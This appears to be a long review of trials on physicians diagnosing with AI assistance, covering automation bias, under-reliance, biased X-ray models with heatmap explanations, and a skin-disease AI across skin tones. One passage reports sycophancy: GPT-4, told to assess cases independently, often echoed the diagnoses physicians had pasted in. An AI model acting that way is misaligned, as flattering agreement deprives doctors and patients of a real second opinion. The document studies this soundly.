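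In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the six cases and the scoring of the 2024 trial. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 so that the physician and the model would each assess the case. The model then produced a table showing where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis, and the physician could discuss the table with the model. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the model's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 gave theirs first and could then revise it.

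Physicians scored 85% when GPT-4 went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without it. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the physicians using it. The three trials compare as follows:

| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | Share of GPT-4's lead that physicians gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | About 1/8 |
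| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | About 9/10 |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 first | 75% | 85% | 87% | About 4/5 |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 second | 75% | 82% | 87% | Over 1/2 |

The last column uses adjusted differences where the researchers reported them. The column is only a rough guide because each figure for GPT-4 alone comes from at most a few dozen answers. In every row, physicians using GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone, so none of these trials found complementary performance.

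Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to their design. They may be right, but none of their physicians used ordinary GPT-4, so the comparison relies on two trials with different participants. Only 8% of Everett's physicians had never used generative AI, and each session began with a demonstration.

Some of the seven-point gain when GPT-4 went second may also have come from physicians simply reconsidering their answers, since the researchers compared their final answers with their own first ones. A group that reconsidered without AI would have shown how much of the gain came from GPT-4.

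The average includes some cases in which physicians did worse after seeing GPT-4's assessment. When GPT-4 gave its assessment after the physician, physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### Who answers first

Physicians scored three points higher overall when GPT-4 went first, but Everett's trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, they scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

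The order also affected the model's answers. When GPT-4 went second, physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the model was instructed to ignore them and assess the case independently. Everett and colleagues checked a random sample of 58 cases, half from each order. When GPT-4 went second, its assessment contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

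Everett's group ran this check after seeing the main results, and the sample is small (48% is 14 cases and 3% is one). But the difference is large, and it fits a known weakness of language models, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

A model that repeats the physician's ideas is less useful as a second opinion. This model listed five diagnoses, so when it repeated all three of the physician's, only two could be ones the physician had missed. The physician may also take the agreement as confirmation. Nearly all of Everett's participants said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list.

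*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its advice before forming their own opinion. In Everett's trial, deferring would usually have helped, because GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than the physicians. Deferring would do harm, though, for a kind of patient the model often gets wrong.

To avoid both problems, the physician and the model must each answer before seeing the other's answer. In Everett's second-opinion order, the physician could have pasted in only the case, and some participants did this by mistake. A hospital could then combine the two independent answers without relying on the physician's judgement of the model.

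### When the model's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in 2025 and published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

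| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors had no effect on those three cases, physicians lost about 28 points on the reasoning score in the cases with bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

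The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that physicians did better with good advice than with flawed advice, but not whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also cannot show that the training was useless, because all the physicians had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse with the flawed advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information misleads, whatever its source. Qazi's trial can't show whether they are right, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. If they are, a hospital should mainly ask how often a source is wrong, and an accurate language model might mislead doctors less often than the sources they already use. However, sources may also differ in how easily doctors can spot their errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that a language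 model's fluent, confident wording makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

The effect also occurs without fluent wording. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

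*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors made the same mistakes as an AI, with and without seeing its advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o followed every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they saw the suggestions and 62.3% when they did not.

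When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Most of what looked like deference was therefore a mistake that doctors also made without seeing the suggestion, and the remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

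### Rejecting good advice

Since trained physicians still followed bad advice, changing how the advice is presented might work better than training. A 2026 trial with 72 physicians tested whether automation bias could be reduced by a nudge, a small change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. With any such remedy, physicians who become more sceptical may reject good advice as well as bad.

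*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. They then saw an answer from an assistant based on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the citations supported its answer and could then change their own.

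Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. How they responded to disagreement depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Assistant right, physician wrong at first | Physician right at first, assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the assistant | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) |
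| None supports it | 17 of 50 switched to the right answer (34%) | 23 of 25 kept the right answer (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 35% figure. When physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, they usually gave up their own correct one. But the researchers didn't randomly assign physicians' opinions of the citations, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more favourably. The citations may therefore have caused less of the difference than the table suggests.

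The same figures show a larger problem with under-reliance. They imply that the assistant was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%, about five percentage points better than the physicians who used it. The physicians kept 61 wrong answers when the assistant was right and gave up 17 correct answers when it was wrong.

Rejecting the assistant's advice made the physicians less accurate even when the advice had no convincing citation. In the 75 disagreements in the bottom row, they ended up right 40 times, but they would have been right 50 times if they had always accepted the assistant's answer. A warning to trust the assistant less would probably have made these physicians less accurate overall, unless it had mainly affected the cases where the assistant was wrong.

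Complementary performance was still possible. The physician and the assistant were both wrong on only 44 of the 736 answers, so someone who always knew which of them to follow would have scored 94%. The physicians could not tell reliably enough when to follow the assistant, even with the sources in front of them.

### Newer models

Developers have replaced most of the models in these trials. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, as are o1-preview and o3, which are used in many comparisons of AI with doctors. Those last two are early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

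*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since extended) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4. It used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, so the notes had the gaps and distractions of ordinary records. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by their likely benefit and harm. Then 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked.

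The physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left out its good recommendations. The physicians also had good ideas that the model lacked. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included the valuable recommendations they left out, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the AI's.

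That calculation shows how well the team could have performed, but a team might not easily reach that level in practice. The calculation adds recommendations that specialists had judged valuable, and a generalist would have to recognise them without knowing the specialists' ratings.

Wu's results also suggest that oversight requires doctors to do more than find and remove bad advice. Following the AI systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the AI failed to recommend something the patient needed. To correct an omission, a doctor has to think of something the AI didn't mention, even when its plan looks complete.

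Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, a medical language model that also searches the scientific literature. Physicians were less accurate on rarer diseases, but PULSE was about equally accurate on common and rare ones. This suggests relying on the model more for rare diseases, but physicians often don't know a disease is rare until they have diagnosed it. PULSE helped physicians correct their first answers and consider more possibilities, though Huang and colleagues saw a risk of automation bias.

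Newer models have now overtaken GPT-5.4 as well. A stronger model would probably raise the scores of physicians who use it, but it could also widen the gap between their scores and those of the model alone.

### Whether doctors should check the AI at all

Based on results like these, Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases (*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, *JAMA*, August 2026). They also argue that having a human correct the AI is likely to worsen its performance. They predict that AI will be ready to work alone in some of these areas by 2030.

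Part of their argument rests on Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial and on the pooled analysis of 106 experiments, in which teams did worse on average than a stronger AI. They suggest two reasons this will continue. People, especially experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Doctors may also lose skills as they come to depend on AI.

The rest of their evidence compares AI with physicians directly. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) give these examples:

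| Task | Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out patients' complaints (share of ratings that were favourable) | 159 simulated consultations | 97% | 50% |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | The same 159 | 90% | 37% |
| Ranking the correct diagnosis first | 377 complex cases, 302 of them for physicians | 60% | 15.9% |
| Recommending the best treatment | 461 real patients | 77.1% | 67.1% |
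| Reaching the right insulin dose (median time) | Real patients with type 2 diabetes | 15 days | Over 56 days |

Google's AMIE produced the first two results and OpenAI's o3 the third. In another of their examples, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, at a lower cost. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so their results are a poor guide to how they would do in a hospital.

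Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. They also note that most studies tested older models, often without instructions suited to the task, which would understate what AI can do. They make an exception for radiology, where they think humans and AI still work best together.

Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a good reason to check how the authors chose their evidence, but they don't make the trial results wrong. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing the article. Prasad, a physician and commentator, thought it entirely possible that doctors with AI would do worse than AI alone.

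#### Who gathers the facts

Robert Wachter, a physician, accepts much of the argument in the *JAMA* article, which criticises his book on AI in medicine. Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote him in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) as agreeing that AI will often outperform humans when it starts from "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But patients often don't know which facts matter. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when ordinary people described the case than when it received a prepared summary.

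The use of written cases is a serious limitation of the trials above. In a written case, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to record, so the model that scores 92% "alone" is relying on a good deal of human work. Written cases also give the physician and the model the same information, so the physician can't add anything about the patient that the model lacks.

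Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the people in the Oxford study were describing someone else's illness and got details wrong, for example by calling the worst headache of a patient's life a bad headache. They also point to AMIE's results with actors playing patients, and above all to the study of 461 real patients. In that study, the AI questioned patients directly through an online chat, and its treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who had access to the AI's recommendations.

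The last study is their best evidence, but it covers a narrow part of medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The patients were using a virtual urgent-care service and had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. In 21% of cases the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything, so physicians would still have had to treat those patients. Physicians who had access to the recommendations may not have read them, in which case the study compares AI with physicians working largely without it.

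#### What counts as better care

Better diagnosis doesn't always lead to better health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure. He wants trials that measure patients' outcomes before AI replaces either clinicians or teams. The Kenyan trial tested clinicians working with AI, so it gives equal reason not to assume that such teams help patients and not to assume that AI alone would.

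Rodman, one of the physicians who replied to Qazi's trial, makes a similar point in an interview with Narang (2026) about a study of language models on real emergency cases. He accepts that the models' diagnostic ability holds up on real clinical data, but says this doesn't mean deploying them would improve care. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home before they know the diagnosis.

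Others argue for keeping a doctor involved for reasons besides accuracy. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), two physicians argue that however accurate AI becomes, someone must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risks and answer for the result. These are reasons for a doctor to discuss the decision with the patient and take responsibility for it, but they don't show that the doctor should also second-guess the AI's diagnosis.

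None of the trials shows physicians improving on a strong language model's own score, which supports Emanuel and colleagues on that point. The trials give less support to the claim that a physician's involvement makes results worse. Physicians scored lower than the AI in the 2024 trial and in Chanda's and Wu's studies, but the 2025 trial and Everett's found no clear loss. How much accuracy a team loses seems to depend partly on how the physician and the model work together.

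The doctor's review also determines who takes the blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably catch the AI's errors. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. The association also wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harm caused by errors in the AI products they require doctors to use.

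## An AI that is wrong for one kind of patient

In the language-model trials, the wrong advice followed no particular pattern, but an AI can also be wrong mainly for one kind of patient. In a study of 457 hospital clinicians, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians notice such a pattern.

The study also tested explanations of the AI's predictions, a safeguard that regulators were relying on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review the reasoning.

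### Three built-in biases

In an online survey, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged separately how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term disease that narrows the airways. The judgments were separate because a patient could have more than one of these conditions.

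The Hospitalist reports that the first two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The next six came with AI predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. For each condition, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores and 226 to see explanations as well.

In three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from a biased one. The researchers did not tell clinicians which was which. The study's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes three biases:

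| Condition the model overdiagnosed | Patients who always got a high score for it |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Those aged 80 or over |
| Heart failure | Those with a body mass index of 30 or over (obesity) |
| COPD | Those whose X-ray had gone through an image-processing filter |

Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two conditions stayed standard. Each clinician therefore saw 18 AI predictions, at most three of them biased. The registration mentions no feedback on answers, so the clinicians apparently did not learn during the survey whether they or the AI had been right.

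The biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high pneumonia score. Some of these patients could really have pneumonia, and for them the model would be right. The bias therefore produced errors only for older patients who didn't have pneumonia, which made the model's error boundary slightly more complicated than its age rule.

The researchers built these biases on purpose, but real models can pick up similar ones from their training data. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) found that neural networks could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.96, and age with an AUC above 0.90. If most of the heart failure patients in the training data are old, a network can learn to rely on signs of age instead of signs of heart failure, which is called shortcut learning. A network trained on X-rays with this skew reached an AUC of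 only 0.66 for heart failure on new patients. A different training method raised this to 0.84, so developers can prevent some of these biases before clinicians encounter them.

### A loss of 11 points

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the clinicians' accuracy in each condition:

| | Scores only | Scores and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
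| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, but Healthcare Dive reports that this gain was not statistically significant.

Explanations also added 1.5 points with the standard model, about the same as with the biased model. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model.

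The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity. This fits the design, because each biased model raised false alarms. In a hospital, such mistakes could lead to unnecessary antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD.

A hospital could easily miss this harm if it looked only at overall accuracy. Suppose the AI were biased for one patient in ten and standard for the rest, and that clinicians responded as they did in the survey. Without explanations, their overall accuracy would change by

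0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 = 1.5 percentage points.

The AI would look like a modest success overall, although the affected patients would be much worse off than without it. Explanations would raise the overall gain to about 3 points but still leave accuracy for these patients 9 points lower than without the AI. Overall accuracy would fall below that of clinicians working alone only if the bias affected more than about a fifth of patients, or about a third with explanations.

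In an editorial published with the study and quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues said they expected the time pressure of clinical work to make such errors worse.

### What the heatmaps showed

The explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that most affected the AI's score. The researchers produced them with Grad-CAM, a common method. When the standard model correctly detected pneumonia, for example, the colour might cover a cloudy area in the lung.

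To create the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because low bone density is a sign of old age. For the heart failure bias, the heatmap highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers considered these explanations obvious, since the model was using only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. They had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

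A clinician who saw heatmap colour on the bones instead of the lungs could have rejected that one prediction without knowing that age was involved. But the heatmap doesn't identify which feature of the bones the AI was responding to. To find the rule, the clinician would have had to realise that the feature was bone density, connect this with age, and work out that the AI would give other old patients a high pneumonia score too.

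A high score could also seem reasonable, because pneumonia is common in very old people and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. A clinician might well accept the prediction without looking closely at the heatmap.

Most participants (66.7%) did not know that an AI could be systematically biased against patients with certain demographic features. The researchers suggested this as one reason the explanations failed. They also thought that clinicians might need more training with heatmaps, and that text might describe the AI's reasoning better than an image. But text also has risks, as the assistant's citations in Chanda's trial showed.

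The heatmaps had another limitation that better training could not fix. They appeared only when the AI's score was above 50, so they could help expose false alarms but not missed diagnoses. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior researchers, gives the example of an AI trained on data in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. It might learn to give women low scores. If it missed a woman's heart failure, the clinician would see no heatmap for that condition.

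### Whether explanations can expose a bias

Other experiments suggest that the problem is not limited to these clinicians. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend an AI that identifies dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. Some versions of the AI relied on an irrelevant clue in the pictures, and the researchers warned only some participants about such clues.

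None of the three kinds of explanation helped people who had no warning detect the problem. Among those who had a warning, only one kind helped, and only when the clue was visible. That kind measures how strongly the AI responds to a feature the user names in advance, so the user must already suspect the right feature.

In separate tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps were worse at revealing a blurred background than a visible tag or stripe. The COPD bias may have been hard to see for a similar reason. An image-processing filter isn't in one particular place on the X-ray, so a heatmap has no obvious spot to highlight.

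Explanations can reveal a bias more easily when they name the patient feature directly. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The AI favoured men, predicting on-time repayment for 60% of them and 40% of women. One version used the applicant's gender, and the other used their college, which could reveal gender because some were women's colleges. The explanations were charts showing how much each feature had influenced the prediction.

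People who saw explanations were more likely to notice the unfairness when the AI used gender, but not when it used the college as a stand-in for gender. Bone density is a similar stand-in for age. The clinicians could read the patient's age in the case description, but the heatmap highlighted bones, so they had to connect bone density to age themselves.

However, noticing the bias did not make people's decisions fairer. In both versions, explanations led people to predict on-time repayment for fewer women, so they followed the biased AI more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people justify the AI's predictions rather than question them.

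Heatmaps may also give a false picture of what an AI has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. They trained the first on pictures in which a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. The network used this clue, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals. They trained the second on pictures in which the watermark was equally common on both, and the third on pictures without it.

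Five popular heatmap methods highlighted the watermark for all three networks, even the one trained without it. Whether a picture contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

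Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but if it has the same weakness, a clinician could not safely infer bias from a heatmap that highlights the bones, because bones stand out on any X-ray. In Jabbour's study, the highlighted bones did point to a real bias, but the clinicians had no way to confirm it.

Heatmaps can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists using an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw heatmaps. A lesion has a definite location, so a radiologist can check the highlighted spot for one. This may help catch individual errors without revealing which patients the AI tends to get wrong, and according to the same article, such explanations may not reliably reveal an AI's use of misleading clues. Jabbour's participants also weren't radiologists,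 and the researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better.

### Three cases are too few for learning

The biases in Jabbour's study were about as simple as the rules that Bansal's players learned. But those players had many rounds and immediate feedback, while Jabbour's clinicians saw at most three biased predictions and apparently got no feedback. The study therefore tests whether clinicians notice a bias within a few cases, with or without a heatmap. It is weak evidence of what they would learn over months of using the same AI.

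Three cases provide little evidence of a pattern, even for someone looking for one. An unbiased AI that gave high pneumonia scores to a third of all patients would give them to three patients in a row about one time in 27. The clinician would also have to notice that these patients were all over 80, among the many other details they might share.

With more cases, a clinician could in principle discover this bias without learning any patient's true diagnosis, by noticing that the AI gives every patient over 80 a high score. A bias learned from real data would probably be harder to see, because it might raise older patients' scores by varying amounts and still leave some of them low.

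Repeated feedback may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw the outcome for each of 60 fictitious patients but still judged a drug more effective for the patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more sensitive to it.

The survey format also makes the results less certain. The participants were young (median age 34), and no real patient depended on their answers. They might have examined the AI's advice more carefully in a hospital, or less carefully if they were short of time.

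### Hiding the wrong predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much of the same team, found a similar loss from wrong AI predictions and tested whether hiding those predictions would prevent it. In the study, 259 clinicians from nine US states were each given nine cases of acute respiratory failure. This time the wrong predictions were mostly the AI's own mistakes, not the result of a built-in bias, and the study did not test explanations.

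The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 of them saw all the AI's predictions. For the remaining 134, the researchers hid the predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed a message saying that the model "defers to you". About 11% of the hidden predictions were in fact correct, to imitate an imperfect system. For the conditions whose predictions the system would hide, the results were:

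| | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Misleading predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave treatment when the patient didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Gave no treatment when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 points, close to the 11.3-point loss in the first study. This supports the finding that clinicians follow wrong predictions, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a group-specific bias.

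Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions the AI scored may have come to mind more easily.

Clinicians who had already used a decision-support tool at work recovered all of their lost accuracy when the system hid the predictions, while the others recovered a quarter of it. Experience may have taught the first group how to interpret a deferral. But that group was also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare the two groups reliably.

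The researchers could choose which predictions to hide because they knew the true diagnoses. A hospital doesn't know these in advance, but if it knew the AI was biased for a particular group, it could hide the scores for that whole group, such as pneumonia scores for every patient over 80. If its clinicians responded like those in the study, they would give fewer unnecessary antibiotics than if they saw the biased scores, but they might leave more patients with pneumonia untreated than if they had no AI.

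## A skin-disease AI used on light and dark skin

Doctors who use an unbiased AI may still do better for some groups of patients than for others. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians and 270 other doctors from 39 countries diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. The AI helped both dermatologists and primary-care physicians, but it helped primary-care physicians less when the patient had dark skin.

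### How the experiment worked

The researchers collected 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases, mostly from online atlases, search engines and textbooks. Of these, 78% showed one of eight diseases, including eczema, Lyme disease, secondary syphilis and a rare cancer called cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. Doctors saw a single photograph without patient history, as they might when a patient sends a picture through a messaging system. They entered up to three possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely.

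Groh and colleagues classified skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from lightest to darkest. Online workers estimated the type in each photograph, and dermatologists corrected their estimates. Types 1 to 4 counted as light skin (68% of images) and types 5 and 6 as dark (32%). The scale has well-known flaws, but the findings held when the researchers divided light from dark skin elsewhere on the scale.

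The study used two versions of the AI. The first was a real image classifier. For the second, the researchers replaced a random 65% of the classifier's wrong answers with correct ones to imitate a better future system.

| | All images | Light skin, eight main diseases | Dark skin, eight main diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real AI | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Enhanced AI | 84% | 84% | 82% |

Each doctor worked with one version, assigned at random, and knew only that it was "not perfectly accurate". If the AI's answer was missing from the doctor's list, the doctor saw that answer as a suggestion and could make it the leading diagnosis, add it to the list, or keep the list unchanged. The doctor then learned the correct diagnosis.

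When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, dermatologists' AI-assisted leading diagnoses were 12 percentage points less accurate, and primary-care physicians' were 7 points less accurate.

### Accuracy with and without the AI

Working alone, dermatologists listed the correct disease for 38% of images and primary-care physicians for 19%. These figures are low partly because doctors had only one photograph and no list of answers to choose from. Accuracy was about four percentage points lower on dark skin for both groups of doctors, a relative drop of 22% for primary-care physicians and 10% for dermatologists.

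The gap was much wider for some diseases. Dermatologists' leading diagnosis was less accurate on dark skin by 20 points for Lyme disease and 18 points for eczema. The typical Lyme rash is a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, but it may look brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin.

With the real AI, results on the eight main diseases improved as follows:

| | Alone | With AI | Gain in points | Relative gain |
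|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, leading diagnosis | 27% | 36% | 9 | 33% |
| Primary-care physicians, leading diagnosis | 13% | 22% | 9 | 69% |
| Dermatologists, whole list | 37% | 60% | 23 | 62% |
| Primary-care physicians, whole list | 17% | 47% | 30 | 176% |

Accuracy on the leading diagnosis rose by nine percentage points in both professions. The relative gain was twice as large for primary-care physicians only because they started lower. The enhanced AI raised this accuracy by about eight points more.

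This is augmentation, but the experiment can't fairly test complementary performance because the real AI chose from nine categories, while the doctors had to think of the disease themselves. Alone, the AI was right on more than half of these images, far more often than either profession's leading diagnoses were.

The real AI widened the gap between light and dark skin by five points among primary-care physicians, both for the leading diagnosis and for the whole list. Among dermatologists, there was no clear evidence that the gap changed. Combining these results with the averages gives approximate figures for leading diagnoses:

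| | Light skin, alone | Light skin, with AI | Dark skin, alone | Dark skin, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 29% | 38% | 24% | 32% |
| Primary-care physicians | 14% | 25% | 11% | 17% |

With the AI, primary-care physicians' accuracy rose by about 11 points on light skin, a gain of roughly three quarters over their unaided accuracy, and by about 6 points on dark skin, a gain of roughly half. The AI still improved diagnosis for patients with dark skin, so withdrawing it would narrow the gap but make diagnosis worse for both groups.

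### Why the gap widened

The AI's accuracy can't explain the wider gap, because the real AI was right slightly more often on dark skin. Wrong advice can't explain much of it either. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of leading diagnoses fell by only 1.2 points in each profession, which could be due to chance. Even if all the correct answers that primary-care physicians lost had been on images of dark skin, they would account for less than two of the five points.

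In MIT News' *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease when looking at images*, Groh says doctors are "pretty good" at rejecting the AI's advice when it is wrong and they are right. But primary-care physicians' initial leading diagnoses were right on only 13% of images, so they had few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change.

The difference must therefore come mostly from correct advice. The AI can correct a doctor only when it is right about a disease that the doctor hasn't listed. If the AI's mistakes were independent of the doctors' mistakes, the averages for primary-care physicians would imply the following:

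| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Images where the AI offers a correct diagnosis the doctor hasn't listed | 46% | 50% |
| Share of those suggestions that doctors add to the list or put first | 69% | 54% |
| Share that doctors make their leading diagnosis | 23% | 11% |

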